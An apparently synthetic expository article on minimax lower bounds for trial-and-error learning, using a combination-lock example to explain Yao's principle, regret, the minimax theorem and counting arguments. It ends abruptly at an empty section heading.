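# Minimax lower bounds on trial-and-error learning in unknown or adversarial environments

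## What counts as a trial, and what a lower bound says

A minimax lower bound is a theorem that every learner needs at least a certain number of attempts to meet a stated requirement in the environment that is worst for that learner. Statisticians prove such theorems about estimates and tests. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results, prove them about trial and error. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) gives the typical form for a statistical test: every test that uses n samples is wrong at least a certain fraction of the time. This includes tests that nobody has invented yet. Similarly, a lower bound on trial and error applies to every agent that has to learn about its environment by acting in it.

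The name "minimax" comes from a game. Rogers describes a player who chooses a procedure and an adversary who, knowing the procedure and the number of samples, chooses the truth on which the procedure does worst. The minimax value is the smallest loss the player can guarantee.

### A lock with 1,000 codes

A lock with a three-digit code has N = 1,000 possible codes, and one of them opens it. When an agent enters a code, it learns only whether the code is right or wrong.

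Each code entered is a *trial*, meaning one attempt that runs from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. Papers also call it an episode, a run or a query. The *environment* is the rule, unknown to the agent, that decides what each action leads to. On this lock the right code determines the rule, so there are 1,000 possible environments. Together they form the *environment class*, the set of environments the agent must be prepared for. In a *deterministic agent*, past observations fully determine the next action. On this lock the agent observes only "wrong" until it succeeds, so a deterministic agent amounts to a list of codes in a fixed order. A *randomised agent* also uses random draws, for example to shuffle the list before it starts.

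A lower bound applies to a whole class of possible locks, not to any particular lock. If the agent knows that no digit repeats, the class shrinks to 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 codes and fewer trials suffice. Knowledge that doesn't rule out candidates helps much less, even when it seems substantial. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) treats a general version of the lock, a set of functions that each equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. The agent has d features from which it could predict every reward to within a small error if it knew the right weights, but it still needs a number of trials that grows at least in proportion to 2^d.

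Most of the theory describes environments as *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines a trial as H steps. At each step the agent sees which of S states it is in, takes one of A actions, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the state, the action and possibly the step number. Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that happened in earlier trials and in the current one so far.

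The lock can be described in this form in two ways. If a whole code is one action, then A = 1,000 and H = 1. If the agent types one digit at a time, then A = 10 and H = 3. In that case the state records the digits typed so far, which gives 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 states, and adding "open" and "shut" makes S = 113. Both descriptions cover the same 1,000 environments, so the value of a formula in S, A and H depends partly on how the task is divided into steps.

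### Reaching a goal and staying safe

Suppose first that the agent only has to open the lock once, and that wrong codes carry no penalty. It can fail 999 times and still succeed. An agent that works through a shuffled list of the codes opens the lock within n trials with probability n/1,000, so every further trial helps.

Now suppose that any wrong code destroys the contents, and that the agent must open the lock without destroying them. It can afford no failures at all. Whatever probabilities it gives to the codes for its first entry, they add up to 1, so at least one code gets a probability of 1/1,000 or less, and if that code is the right one the agent almost certainly fails. More trials do not help here, because there is nothing left to try for. In environments where the danger recurs, each further trial is one more chance to go wrong. (An agent that may leave the keypad alone stays safe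 trivially. Safety theorems with any content therefore also demand useful performance, or assume that no idle action is safe.)

*Regret* is a measure between these two requirements, because it counts failures without forbidding them. It is the difference between the total reward a reference policy would have collected, usually the best policy for that environment, and the total the agent collected. If opening the lock gives a reward of 1 each time, an agent that first opens it on trial 400 and reuses the code on every later trial has a regret of 399. After 39,900 trials, its average regret is 0.01 per trial. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of averaging to turn a regret guarantee into a guarantee about a single policy: pick one of the policies the agent used, uniformly at random, and its expected shortfall equals the average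 regret.

### Resets and a single life

The lock example makes the generous assumption that the lock returns to its starting position after each wrong code. *Type of tasks*, a page in Hugging Face's reinforcement learning course, contrasts episodic tasks, such as a video-game level that ends when the player dies or finishes, with continuing tasks, which have no final state. In the episodic setting of Chen and colleagues, every trial begins in a state drawn from the same distribution, whatever happened in the trial before. The agent can learn across trials only because it keeps its memory when the environment resets.

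Some models don't fix the length of a trial. In *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2021), a trial ends when the agent reaches the goal state, so the first trial never ends if the agent never gets there. Other models give the agent more freedom than resets do. With what Chen and colleagues call a generative model, or simulator, the agent can sample the result of any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

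Resets matter mainly because they limit the damage from a mistake. The hard environments that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues construct contain a "bad" state that gives no reward and that no action leaves. An agent that enters it gets nothing for the rest of that trial, but starts the next one back in the initial waiting state. Without the reset, the same state is a *trap*, from which the agent can never return to good performance. If a wrong code jams the lock until midnight, the agent needs at most 1,000 days. If a wrong code jams it for good, the agent has only one trial, and a theorem about the number of trials needed no longer applies.

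### Three quantities: ε, δ and q

Requirements on learners usually carry two tolerances, and a third small number often appears beside them.

The *accuracy* ε is how far below the best achievable performance the agent may end up. The *failure probability* δ is the permitted chance that the whole learning procedure goes wrong, or that a conclusion drawn from trials is false. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues combine the two in a condition on the policy that the agent recommends when it stops learning:

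$$\Pr[\text{value of the recommended policy} \le \text{best value} - \varepsilon] \le \delta.$$

The *per-trial failure rate* q is the chance that a system fails in a single trial once it has finished learning and is fixed.

The lock example shows how δ, q and ε differ. An agent that tries 950 of the 1,000 codes in random order and then gives up has δ = 0.05, because the right code is among the 50 untried ones in one case out of twenty. If the agent finds the code but then mistypes it once in 200 entries, q = 0.005. The best possible policy opens the lock every time, so this one falls short by 0.005, which meets a requirement of ε = 0.01 but violates one of ε = 0.001. δ applies once, to learning the code, while q applies to every trial afterward and produces an average of five failures over 1,000 trials.

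To get from single trials to many, proofs rely on the *union bound*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances:

$$\Pr[E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_n] \le \Pr[E_1] + \dots + \Pr[E_n].$$

With q = 0.005, the chance of any failure in 20 trials is at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. If the trials are independent, the chance is about 0.095, but the upper bound is widely used because it holds even without independence. The bound is no longer useful once the sum passes 1.

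Proofs also use the union bound in reverse, dividing a total allowed probability of failure among the possible failures. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021), which analyses learning under a safety constraint, allows each of the S states a probability of δ/S that the agent visits it too rarely to know it, so the probability that this happens to at least one state is at most δ. For the digit-by-digit lock with δ = 0.05, each of the 113 states would get about 0.00044.

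### For every agent there is an environment

An agent that enters the codes in numerical order needs all 1,000 trials if the right code is 999. An agent that uses any other order also needs all 1,000 if the right code is the one it tries last. So for every deterministic agent there is an environment in which it needs at least 1,000 trials, which is a lower bound.

Swapping the order of the two phrases makes the claim false, because no single environment defeats every agent. An agent that happens to try 999 first, for example, opens the lock with that code at once. The hard environment depends on the agent, and may also depend on how many trials the agent gets. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) makes this point about a theorem on yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose that a class of classifiers can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Then for any learner that sees m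 samples, randomised or not, there is a data distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors there. The distribution depends on both the learner and m, and Sutherland warns that there need not be a single distribution on which the learner keeps failing however many samples it sees.

An *upper bound* shows that a particular agent meets the requirement within some number of trials in every environment of the class. As Sutherland observes, someone who has only upper bounds cannot tell whether a learner really fails or the proof just wasn't good enough. When the upper and lower bounds are equal, they *match*, and the agent that achieves the upper bound is minimax-optimal. For deterministic agents on the lock, both bounds are 1,000.

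Usually, "matching" bounds agree only up to a constant factor. Rogers shows that any estimate of the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², made from n samples, has a worst-case squared error of at least σ²/(8en), where e ≈ 2.718. The plain average of the samples achieves σ²/n, which is larger by a factor of about 22.

In reinforcement learning the slack can be far larger. Chen and colleagues analyse UCB-VI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates of what each action is worth. Their regret bound for it matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, only once the number of trials exceeds the order of S³AH³. For the digit-by-digit lock that is about 390 million trials, constants aside, although working through a list of combinations solves the problem in 1,000. Later work set out to reduce or remove this threshold. In general, a claim that two bounds match is about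 their growth rates, and the match may begin only at a number of trials that nobody will reach.

### Worst case, average case, each case

The numerical-order agent opens the lock on trial 1 if the code is 000 and on trial 1,000 if it is 999. Each figure describes one instance. The average over all codes, weighted equally, is 500.5 trials. This average depends on the distribution of codes, so it would change if owners chose birthdays. Rogers's reason for working with the worst case is that in general nobody knows how likely each possible truth is. The drawback is that the worst case may look nothing like the cases that arise, which is why Sutherland calls such bounds extremely "worst-case".

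An agent can succeed in every environment in a class even when no fixed number of trials is enough for the whole class. For example, a lock's code may be any whole number. For any agent and any fixed number of trials, there is some code that the agent will almost certainly not have tried, so no fixed number is enough for all such locks. Yet an agent that counts up from zero opens every one of them, because it tries code k on trial k + 1.

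The standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model in learning theory requires a single sample size that suffices for every distribution in the class. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) criticizes this model for letting the worst distribution change with the sample size, and shows that a problem can be unlearnable in the PAC sense even though the error falls exponentially fast for each fixed distribution. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) gives a similar example with squared error. In the worst case, no deterministic learner beats the constant guess of 1/2 at any sample size, but learning is nearly exponentially fast for each fixed distribution.

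Minimax lower bounds on trials limit what an agent can guarantee in advance across a class of environments, but the agent may still do much better in the environment it actually meets. Ruling this out requires a stronger kind of lower bound. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) compares the two definitions. The PAC version, which is the kind used in minimax bounds on trials, allows a different hard distribution at each sample size. The "universal" version requires, for every learner, a single distribution that stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes.

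Proofs of these worst-case bounds still use averages. By Yao's principle, a randomised agent's worst-case loss is at least the best deterministic agent's average loss on any distribution over environments. To prove its lower bound, *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* therefore needs only one distribution on which every deterministic learner does badly on average.

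## The zero-sum game between agent and environment

Yao's principle comes from a two-player game. The first player chooses a deterministic agent, the second chooses an environment, and the payoff is the number of trials the agent needs in that environment. The first player minimizes this number and the second maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum. The second player is conventionally called "nature", but this is only a way to describe the worst case, and the environment need not be hostile or have aims.

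### Three codes, six search orders

For a lock with three codes, A, B and C, the whole game fits in a small table. Repeating a code that has failed only wastes a trial, so the deterministic agents worth considering are the six orders in which to try the codes. Each entry is the number of trials until the lock opens. (The agent has to enter the last code even after ruling out the other two, so that entry counts as a trial.)

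| Search order | Code is A | Code is B | Code is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With fixed choices, the number of trials depends on who moves first. If the agent must announce the order in which it will try the codes before nature chooses, nature picks the last code on the list and the agent needs 3 trials. If nature must announce the code first, the agent enters it at once and needs 1 trial.

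Random draws remove this dependence. A randomised agent is a *mixture* over the rows of the table, because it could make all its random draws before the first trial and write them down. Its notes and observations would then determine every action, so it would act exactly like one of the deterministic agents, chosen at random. Conversely, as Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) note in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, any lottery over deterministic policies in an MDP is equivalent to a single policy that randomises as it goes along. Nature's mixture is a probability distribution over the columns, which are the environments.

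### From the worst case to an average

Let M(i, j) be the number of trials that deterministic agent i needs in environment j. Let λ(i) be the probability that a randomised agent acts as deterministic agent i, and let μ(j) be the probability of environment j under some distribution over environments. The proof of the lower-bound half of Yao's principle has three steps.

First, the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. The agent's expected cost in its worst environment is therefore at least its expected cost averaged over μ:

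$$\max_j \sum_i \lambda(i)\, M(i,j) \;\ge\; \sum_j \mu(j) \sum_i \lambda(i)\, M(i,j).$$

Second, the right-hand side is a sum over all pairs of agent and environment, and the order of adding makes no difference:

$$\sum_j \mu(j) \sum_i \lambda(i)\, M(i,j) \;=\; \sum_i \lambda(i) \sum_j \mu(j)\, M(i,j).$$

Third, this is now a weighted average over deterministic agents, and an average is at least as large as its smallest member:

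$$\sum_i \lambda(i) \sum_j \mu(j)\, M(i,j) \;\ge\; \min_i \sum_j \mu(j)\, M(i,j).$$

The final expression does not contain λ, so it bounds the worst-case cost of every randomised agent. The distribution μ was arbitrary, so any choice of it gives a valid bound. As *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) points out, this direction requires only interchanging the order of summation, with no game theory.

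On the three-code lock, let μ give each code a probability of 1/3. Every row of the table then averages (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so the best row does too. Therefore every agent, randomised or not, needs an expected 2 or more trials for at least one code.

An agent can achieve this with one coin flip. On heads it tries A, B, C, and on tails it tries C, B, A. If the code is A or C, the agent needs 1 or 3 trials with equal probability, and if the code is B, it always needs 2. The expected number of trials is 2 for every code, so the value of the game is 2. The uniform distribution is an optimal mixture for nature, and the coin flip is an optimal mixture for the agent, as is choosing among all six orders with equal probability.

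The same argument works for N codes. Under the uniform distribution the right code is equally likely to be at each place in any list without repeats, so every such list needs on average

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

trials. An agent that flips a coin and runs through the list forward or backward finds the code in place k after k trials or after N + 1 − k, which also averages (N + 1)/2. For the lock with 1,000 codes the value is 500.5, compared with 1,000 for the best deterministic agent. Random draws save almost half the trials in the worst case, but they can't save more than that.

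### What the minimax theorem adds

On the lock, the lower bound and the best agent's performance meet exactly. For finite games this is always possible. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem, which for this game reads

$$\min_\lambda \max_j \sum_i \lambda(i)\, M(i,j) \;=\; \max_\mu \min_i \sum_j \mu(j)\, M(i,j).$$

In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms and their inputs. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* calls the left side, which is the best guarantee a randomised agent can give, the randomised complexity of the problem. It calls the right side, which is the best bound the three-step argument can give, the distributional complexity.

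The inequality alone is enough to prove a lower bound. The equality also guarantees that if the value of the game is v, some distribution over environments gives a lower bound of exactly v. So when a bound from this method is too low, either the distribution was poorly chosen or the estimate of what the best deterministic agent can do against it was loose.

Finiteness matters much more for the equality than for the inequality. With infinitely many environments, the second step swaps integrals instead of sums, which requires technical conditions. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) covers such a case, where algorithms look for the minimum of a convex function by querying its value at chosen points, and there are infinitely many possible functions. The paper checks that the failure events are measurable, meaning that they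 have well-defined probabilities. Tonelli's theorem, a standard result on exchanging integrals, then permits the swap.

The equality can fail badly. Suppose a lock opens only if the agent holds a key down for at least some secret whole number of seconds, and the agent has one trial and must fix the holding time in advance. Take the chance of failure as the payoff. However the agent randomizes its holding time, a large enough secret number brings its chance of failure arbitrarily close to 1. But if nature first commits to a distribution over secret numbers, the agent can choose a holding time that succeeds with probability 99.9%, or any other probability below 100%. So no distribution proves a lower bound above 0, even though the true answer is 1. *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2023) notes more generally that where the original game has no attained minimum and maximum,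 the reversed game may give a lower bound that isn't tight.

### A fixed number of trials

Often the agent has a fixed budget of T trials, and the payoff can then be the chance that it doesn't find the code in time, instead of the expected number of trials. M(i, j) is 1 if agent i fails to open lock j within T trials, and 0 if it succeeds. The three steps apply unchanged, because they don't depend on what M represents. *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* sets up the classical principle in the same way, with algorithms of limited complexity as one player's options and the chance of success as the payoff.

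Let the code again be uniform over N possibilities. A deterministic agent that has seen only failures enters at most T different codes, so it misses the right one with probability at least 1 − T/N. By Yao's principle, every randomised agent then has a chance of failure of at least 1 − T/N on some lock. To match this, an agent can start at a random place in the list and work forward, returning to the beginning after the last code. Each code is then among the first T with probability T/N exactly. The value of the game is

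$$1 - \frac{T}{N}.$$

For three codes, the value is 2/3 with one trial and 1/3 with two. The coin-flip agent, which was optimal for the expected number of trials, is a bad choice here. With T = 1 it enters A or C and never B, so it always fails on a lock with code B. So an agent's best mixture depends on the payoff, even when nature's best distribution is the same for both payoffs. Choosing the starting place at random is optimal in both games.

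The two values agree. The expected number of trials is the sum, over T = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the chance that the agent still hasn't succeeded after T trials. For three codes, this gives 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2.

*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms* also uses Yao's principle with a fixed budget. If every deterministic algorithm with T queries misses the required accuracy with some probability above 1/2 on a function drawn from the hard distribution, then randomised algorithms need more than T queries in the worst case. The proof never calculates an expected number of queries.

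Infinite classes cause less trouble in this game than in the key-holding example. If the code can be any whole number, a uniform distribution over the first N codes gives a lower bound of 1 − T/N on the agent's chance of failure, which approaches 1 as N grows. The agent's worst-case chance of failure is also 1, so the two sides agree. No single distribution is hardest, however, because the T most likely codes under any distribution have positive total probability, and an agent that tries them fails with probability less than 1.

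### How to find a hard distribution

Solving the game on a computer would give nature's optimal mixture, but for the lock with 1,000 codes the table would need a row for each of the 1,000! search orders, a number with 2,568 digits. People who prove lower bounds instead guess a distribution, work out how well a deterministic agent can do against it, and compare the result with the best agent they know. *Minimax Principle*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, explains that people do this because lower bounds on distributional complexity are often easier to prove. A deterministic agent for the lock is just a list of codes in the order it tries them, so the proof only has to count positions on the list.

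A poor guess still gives a true bound, but a weak one. On the three-code lock, the best reply to any distribution is to try the codes from most to least probable. This takes an average of

$$2 - (\text{largest probability} - \text{smallest probability})$$

trials. If the code is A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each, the bound is 1.75. If the code is always A, the bound falls to 1, which says only that the agent must enter something. The formula also shows that the uniform distribution is the only one that gives 2.

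When the environments are interchangeable, symmetry shows without any formula that no distribution is harder than the uniform one. Suppose we draw a lock from a lopsided distribution over the three codes, then rename the codes at random. For an agent that knows the renaming, the problem is exactly as hard as before, because the agent can rename the codes on its list. An agent that doesn't know the renaming can't do any better, and to that agent all three codes are equally likely. The uniform distribution is therefore at least as hard as the lopsided one.

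Symmetry determines less about the worst case when environments differ in more than their labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for worst-case distributions in *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", that give rewards with unknown probabilities. They considered only Beta distributions, with a separate one for each arm. With two arms, the agent's regret was highest when both had the same distribution, as symmetry suggests, but that distribution wasn't uniform. When rewards lost 10% of their value at each step, it was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8), which gives somewhat more weight than a uniform distribution to arms that almost always or almost never give a reward. The shape changed with the number of arms and the discount rate.

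Yao's principle doesn't show how to find a hard input distribution. *A Simple and General Problem and its Optimal Randomized Online Algorithm Design* (2015) criticizes having to pick a random input for the lower bound and a random algorithm for the upper bound, then rely on luck for the bounds to match. The criticism is fair, though when the bounds do match, they prove that both choices are optimal. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, also point out that a distribution chosen to be hard at one error level can be easy at another.

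### A proof device, not a belief

A natural objection to the lock bound is that people don't choose codes uniformly, so an agent that knows their habits will usually need far fewer than 500.5 trials. This is true, but the bound makes no claim about how people choose codes. Its conclusion is that for every agent there is at least one code for which the expected number of trials is 500.5 or more. The uniform distribution appears only inside the proof. (Whether such a code ever turns up in practice is an empirical matter.)

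Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish two readings of a distribution over environments. In the first, the distribution is the agent's own belief about which environment is likely, and the agent should plan accordingly. In the second, nature selects the distribution, possibly to make the agent's task as hard as it can. Lower bounds use the second reading. The agent need not believe in the hard distribution μ or know about it, and knowing μ would not let it beat the bound, because the minimum over deterministic agents already includes agents designed with full knowledge of μ.

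Confusing the two readings can also produce bad agents. Against the uniform distribution on the three-code lock, all six orders take an average of 2 trials. An agent that took this distribution as its belief would have no reason to randomise, so it could settle on A, B, C and need 3 trials in the worst case. More generally, Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that a policy that is optimal against the worst-case distribution isn't necessarily a minimax policy, which may have to mix several such policies.

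### The same game with regret as the payoff

Kleine Buening and colleagues explain why total reward isn't a good payoff for agents that keep earning rewards after they first succeed. If nature may choose any environment, it can choose one in which every reward is zero, and then all agents do equally badly. Regret avoids this problem because the reference policy also earns nothing in such an environment, so the agent's regret is zero.

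If the agent has enough trials to try every code on the lock, its regret is the number of failed trials before the first success. The game with N codes therefore has a value of (N − 1)/2, which is 1 for three codes.

*Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over a distribution μ, which in this literature is a *prior*. Writing R(λ, j) for the expected regret of randomised agent λ in environment j, the duality is

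$$\min_\lambda \max_j R(\lambda, j) \;=\; \max_\mu \min_\lambda \sum_j \mu(j)\, R(\lambda, j).$$

The left side is the minimax regret, and the right side is the Bayesian regret of the best agent under the worst prior. As before, the three steps alone show that the left side is at least the right side, but equality requires further conditions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove equality for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon. They write each policy as a mixture of deterministic ones, which makes the average regret linear in both players' mixtures, and then apply the standard minimax theorem. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) takes a similar approach to bandits whose arms change over time, adopting strict conditions so that the most basic version of the theorem is enough.

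Two other papers relax finiteness. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, allow infinitely many MDPs, described by a parameter. They require regret to be bounded and to vary continuously with the parameter, whose range must be compact. If the parameter is a list of numbers, this means the range is bounded and includes its limit points. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, place no restriction on the environments. In their setting, an adversary secretly fixes a sequence of outcomes in advance, and the agent sees only a signal after each action. Equality holds if the agent has finitely many actions, even when nature's priors are limited to those with weight on finitely many sequences. This result does not cover the key-holding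 lock, whose agent chooses among infinitely many holding times.

The equality also helps prove upper bounds. If for each prior some agent has Bayesian regret of at most K, then the minimax regret is also at most K, even if the agent differs from prior to prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this to show that the minimax regret is at most √(2kn) for bandits with k arms, n rounds and losses between 0 and 1. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 447, half of the best previous bound. However, the argument proves that a good agent exists but doesn't show how to build one.

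Duality does suggest what a minimax agent looks like. According to *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), if the game has a value, an "equalising" policy is optimal for some worst-case prior. The coin-flip agent is an example, since its expected performance is the same for all three codes. In general, performance has to be equal only across environments to which the worst-case prior gives some weight, and the agent may do better in the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues solved a small case with two MDPs and a horizon of five steps. Two policies were optimal against the worst prior, one of them better when the first MDP was more likely and the other when the second was. The minimax policy had the same regret for every prior. With 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal for a uniform prior.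 With infinitely many possible MDPs, they could only approximate the minimax policy. The approximation was still the most robust of the three policies they compared across six priors, although nothing guarantees that it is a good one in that setting.

The duality depends on measuring regret against a reference policy that is optimal for the true environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it fails if the reference policy is optimal only for the prior. Suppose a lock has two possible codes and the agent gets one attempt. If nature announces its prior first, the agent can copy the reference policy and have zero regret. If the agent commits first, its best choice is to enter each code with probability 1/2. Nature then puts all its weight on one code, so the reference policy always opens the lock and the agent's regret is 1/2. The gap arises because the reference policy's reward is not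 linear in the prior, so the minimax theorem no longer applies. If the reference policy instead always enters the correct code, the regret is 1/2 whichever player moves first.

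## Counting arguments: how many attempts it takes to find a goal

By Yao's principle, a lower bound for deterministic agents in a random environment implies a lower bound for all agents. For search problems, we can often prove such a bound by counting the different guesses an agent could make before it succeeds and comparing that number with the number of places where the goal could be.

### When every failure looks the same

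On a lock with N codes, a deterministic agent's guesses form a fixed list, g₁, g₂, ..., g_T, and for a uniformly random code its chance of success within T trials is at most T/N. The union bound gives the same limit in a form that extends to locks with more informative answers. Each guess is right with probability 1/N, so

$$\Pr[\text{success within } T \text{ trials}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[g_t = \text{code}] \;=\; \frac{T}{N}.$$

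An agent that learns from its failures does no better on a lock with 1,000 codes than one that works through a fixed list of them. Adaptivity means letting the next action depend on what happened before, and on this lock every guess before the first success fails. After 900 different wrong codes, only 100 candidates remain, and the next guess is right with probability 1/100. But the agent makes guess 901 only if the first 900 fail, which has probability 100/1,000. The chance of succeeding on exactly that guess is therefore 100/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000, the same as for every other place on the list.

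The same reasoning applies to a team. Suppose m agents make T trials each and share every result at once. Every result is "wrong" until one of them succeeds, so the team's guesses form a fixed list of length mT, and its chance of success is at most mT/N. Searching in parallel therefore takes less time but doesn't reduce the total number of trials needed. Ten agents with 50 trials each have at most a 50% chance of opening the lock with 1,000 codes. They can reach 50% without sharing results if they divide up the codes beforehand. If each agent instead picks 50 codes at random, their choices overlap and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

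The argument also works when several codes open the lock. If there are K such codes, placed at random, each guess succeeds with probability K/N, and the bound becomes TK/N. With 20 working codes among 1,000, an agent needs at least 25 trials for an even chance. The difficulty depends on the fraction of candidates that work, so even a huge set of candidates can be easy to search if a large fraction of them work.

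### Answers that carry information

Now suppose that a wrong code produces one of k different messages. The agent's guess on trial t can depend on the t − 1 messages before it, so there are at most k^(t−1) codes that it might enter on that trial. The agent succeeds only if one of these possible guesses, after some history of messages, is the right code. Each is right with probability 1/N, so the union bound over histories gives

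$$\Pr[\text{success within } T \text{ trials}] \;\le\; \frac{1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1}}{N} \;\le\; \frac{k^T}{N} \quad \text{for } k \ge 2.$$

With k = 1, the sum in the middle is T, which is the earlier bound.

If a wrong code makes the lock display "higher" or "lower", then k = 2 and the sum is 2^T − 1. With nine trials an agent can succeed on at most 511 of the 1,000 codes. With ten trials the limit is 1,023, so the bound no longer rules out success on every code. The agent can achieve this by repeatedly entering the middle remaining code and discarding the half that the message rules out. One informative bit per failure therefore reduces the requirement from 1,000 trials to 10. If the code had three more digits, the agent would need 1,000,000 trials without these messages but only 20 with them.

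The bound from counting histories is always true, but it can be far too low because it depends only on the number of possible messages, not on what they mean. If the lock shows a red or a green light at random after each wrong code, the formula still allows success in ten trials, although the lights are useless and the agent needs up to 1,000.

### Trees and chains

An agent often has to find a whole sequence of actions. A lock with six digits, typed one at a time, has A = 10 actions per step and H = 6 steps. If the lock reacts only after the sixth digit, the possible trials form a tree with A^H = 1,000,000 paths, one of which ends in success. Each trial tests one path, so T trials succeed with probability at most T/1,000,000.

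RL Theory's lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning* turn this counting argument into a proof about MDPs. A state is the string of actions taken so far. There are A^H versions of the MDP, which share all states and transitions but each reward a different sequence of H actions. A policy's expected reward is the reward times the probability that it follows the entire rewarded sequence, so to collect at least half of the best possible total, it must follow that sequence with probability at least 1/2. Finding such a policy is therefore as hard as finding the one nonzero entry in an array of length A^H, which takes on the order of A^H queries.

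Knowing how actions move the agent through the tree does not help in this construction, because the agent is uncertain only about where the reward is. Approximate features may not help much either, as with the d features on the single-step lock. In the notes, such features approximately predict each action's value under any policy, but for a fixed error the number of queries still grows exponentially with H until it reaches a limit exponential in d.

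The problem becomes easy if the lock displays, after each failure, how many digits were right before the first mistake. This is a chain, and the agent can solve it one position at a time. Every failed trial rules out one digit at the position of the first mistake. Each of the six positions has nine wrong digits, so the agent fails at most 54 times and opens the lock by trial 55. The rule of thumb, A × H, gives 60 trials, compared with a million for the tree. A seventh digit would multiply the tree's million by ten but add only nine trials to the chain's worst case.

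No agent can do much better on the chain. If the code is random, the agent tries an average of at least 4.5 wrong digits at each position, whatever order it uses, and so needs at least 6 × 4.5 + 1 = 28 trials on average. By Yao's principle, every randomised agent needs an expected 28 or more trials on some code. Counting histories shows only that the agent needs at least nine trials to be certain of success. This bound is weaker because the formula treats all six possible messages after a failure, from zero to five correct digits, as equally useful, whereas on most trials the agent makes no progress.

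### How much feedback is enough

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a richer range of feedback on the same kind of problem. An agent must produce a hidden sequence of reasoning steps and receives a comment after each attempt. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which each attempt's reward can still be uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. Their results, in the notation of the lock and without constant factors, are as follows.

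| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | A = 10, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | A^H | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | A × H | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | H | 6 |
| All the correct steps | constant | about 1 |

These figures are upper bounds on a measure of difficulty. Xu and colleagues use the measure to bound the regret of their algorithm, HELiX, so the table alone doesn't show that any agent must make that many attempts. The calculations for the tree and the chain do show that the growth rates in the first two rows are unavoidable. The results assume that the agent can interpret the comments and that the comments are accurate on average. If the feedback is random text, the measure is infinite.

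Feedback that arrives only after a trial can still be useful. Suppose the six-digit lock displays, after each trial, how many digits are correct but not which ones. An agent can then change one digit at a time, see whether the total rises, falls or stays the same, and find the code in fewer than 60 trials.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) makes a more general comparison by dividing the H steps of a trial into m segments, with one signal per segment. If the signal is the sum of the rewards in the segment, more segments hardly speed up learning. If the signal is binary, the upper and lower bounds on regret both depend on exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With H·r_max = 20, this exponential is about 22,000 for one segment and about 7.4 for five.

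Even a numerical total reward can give an agent too little information to learn quickly when the problem is large. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps and known transitions, in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. An agent that sees only the total reward of each trial needs a number of trials exponential in d, while about d²/ε² trials are enough if it sees the reward of each step.

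However, Chen, Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from totals alone, in a number of trials roughly proportional to C·H³/ε². Here C is the *coverability* of the MDP, which measures how many situations its policies can lead to. An MDP with S states and A actions has a coverability of at most S × A. The six-digit tree has a coverability of a million, because no two codes lead through the same final state and action. An algorithm can therefore learn quickly from a single reward at the end if the possible paths pass through few shared states.

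### Wasting the information

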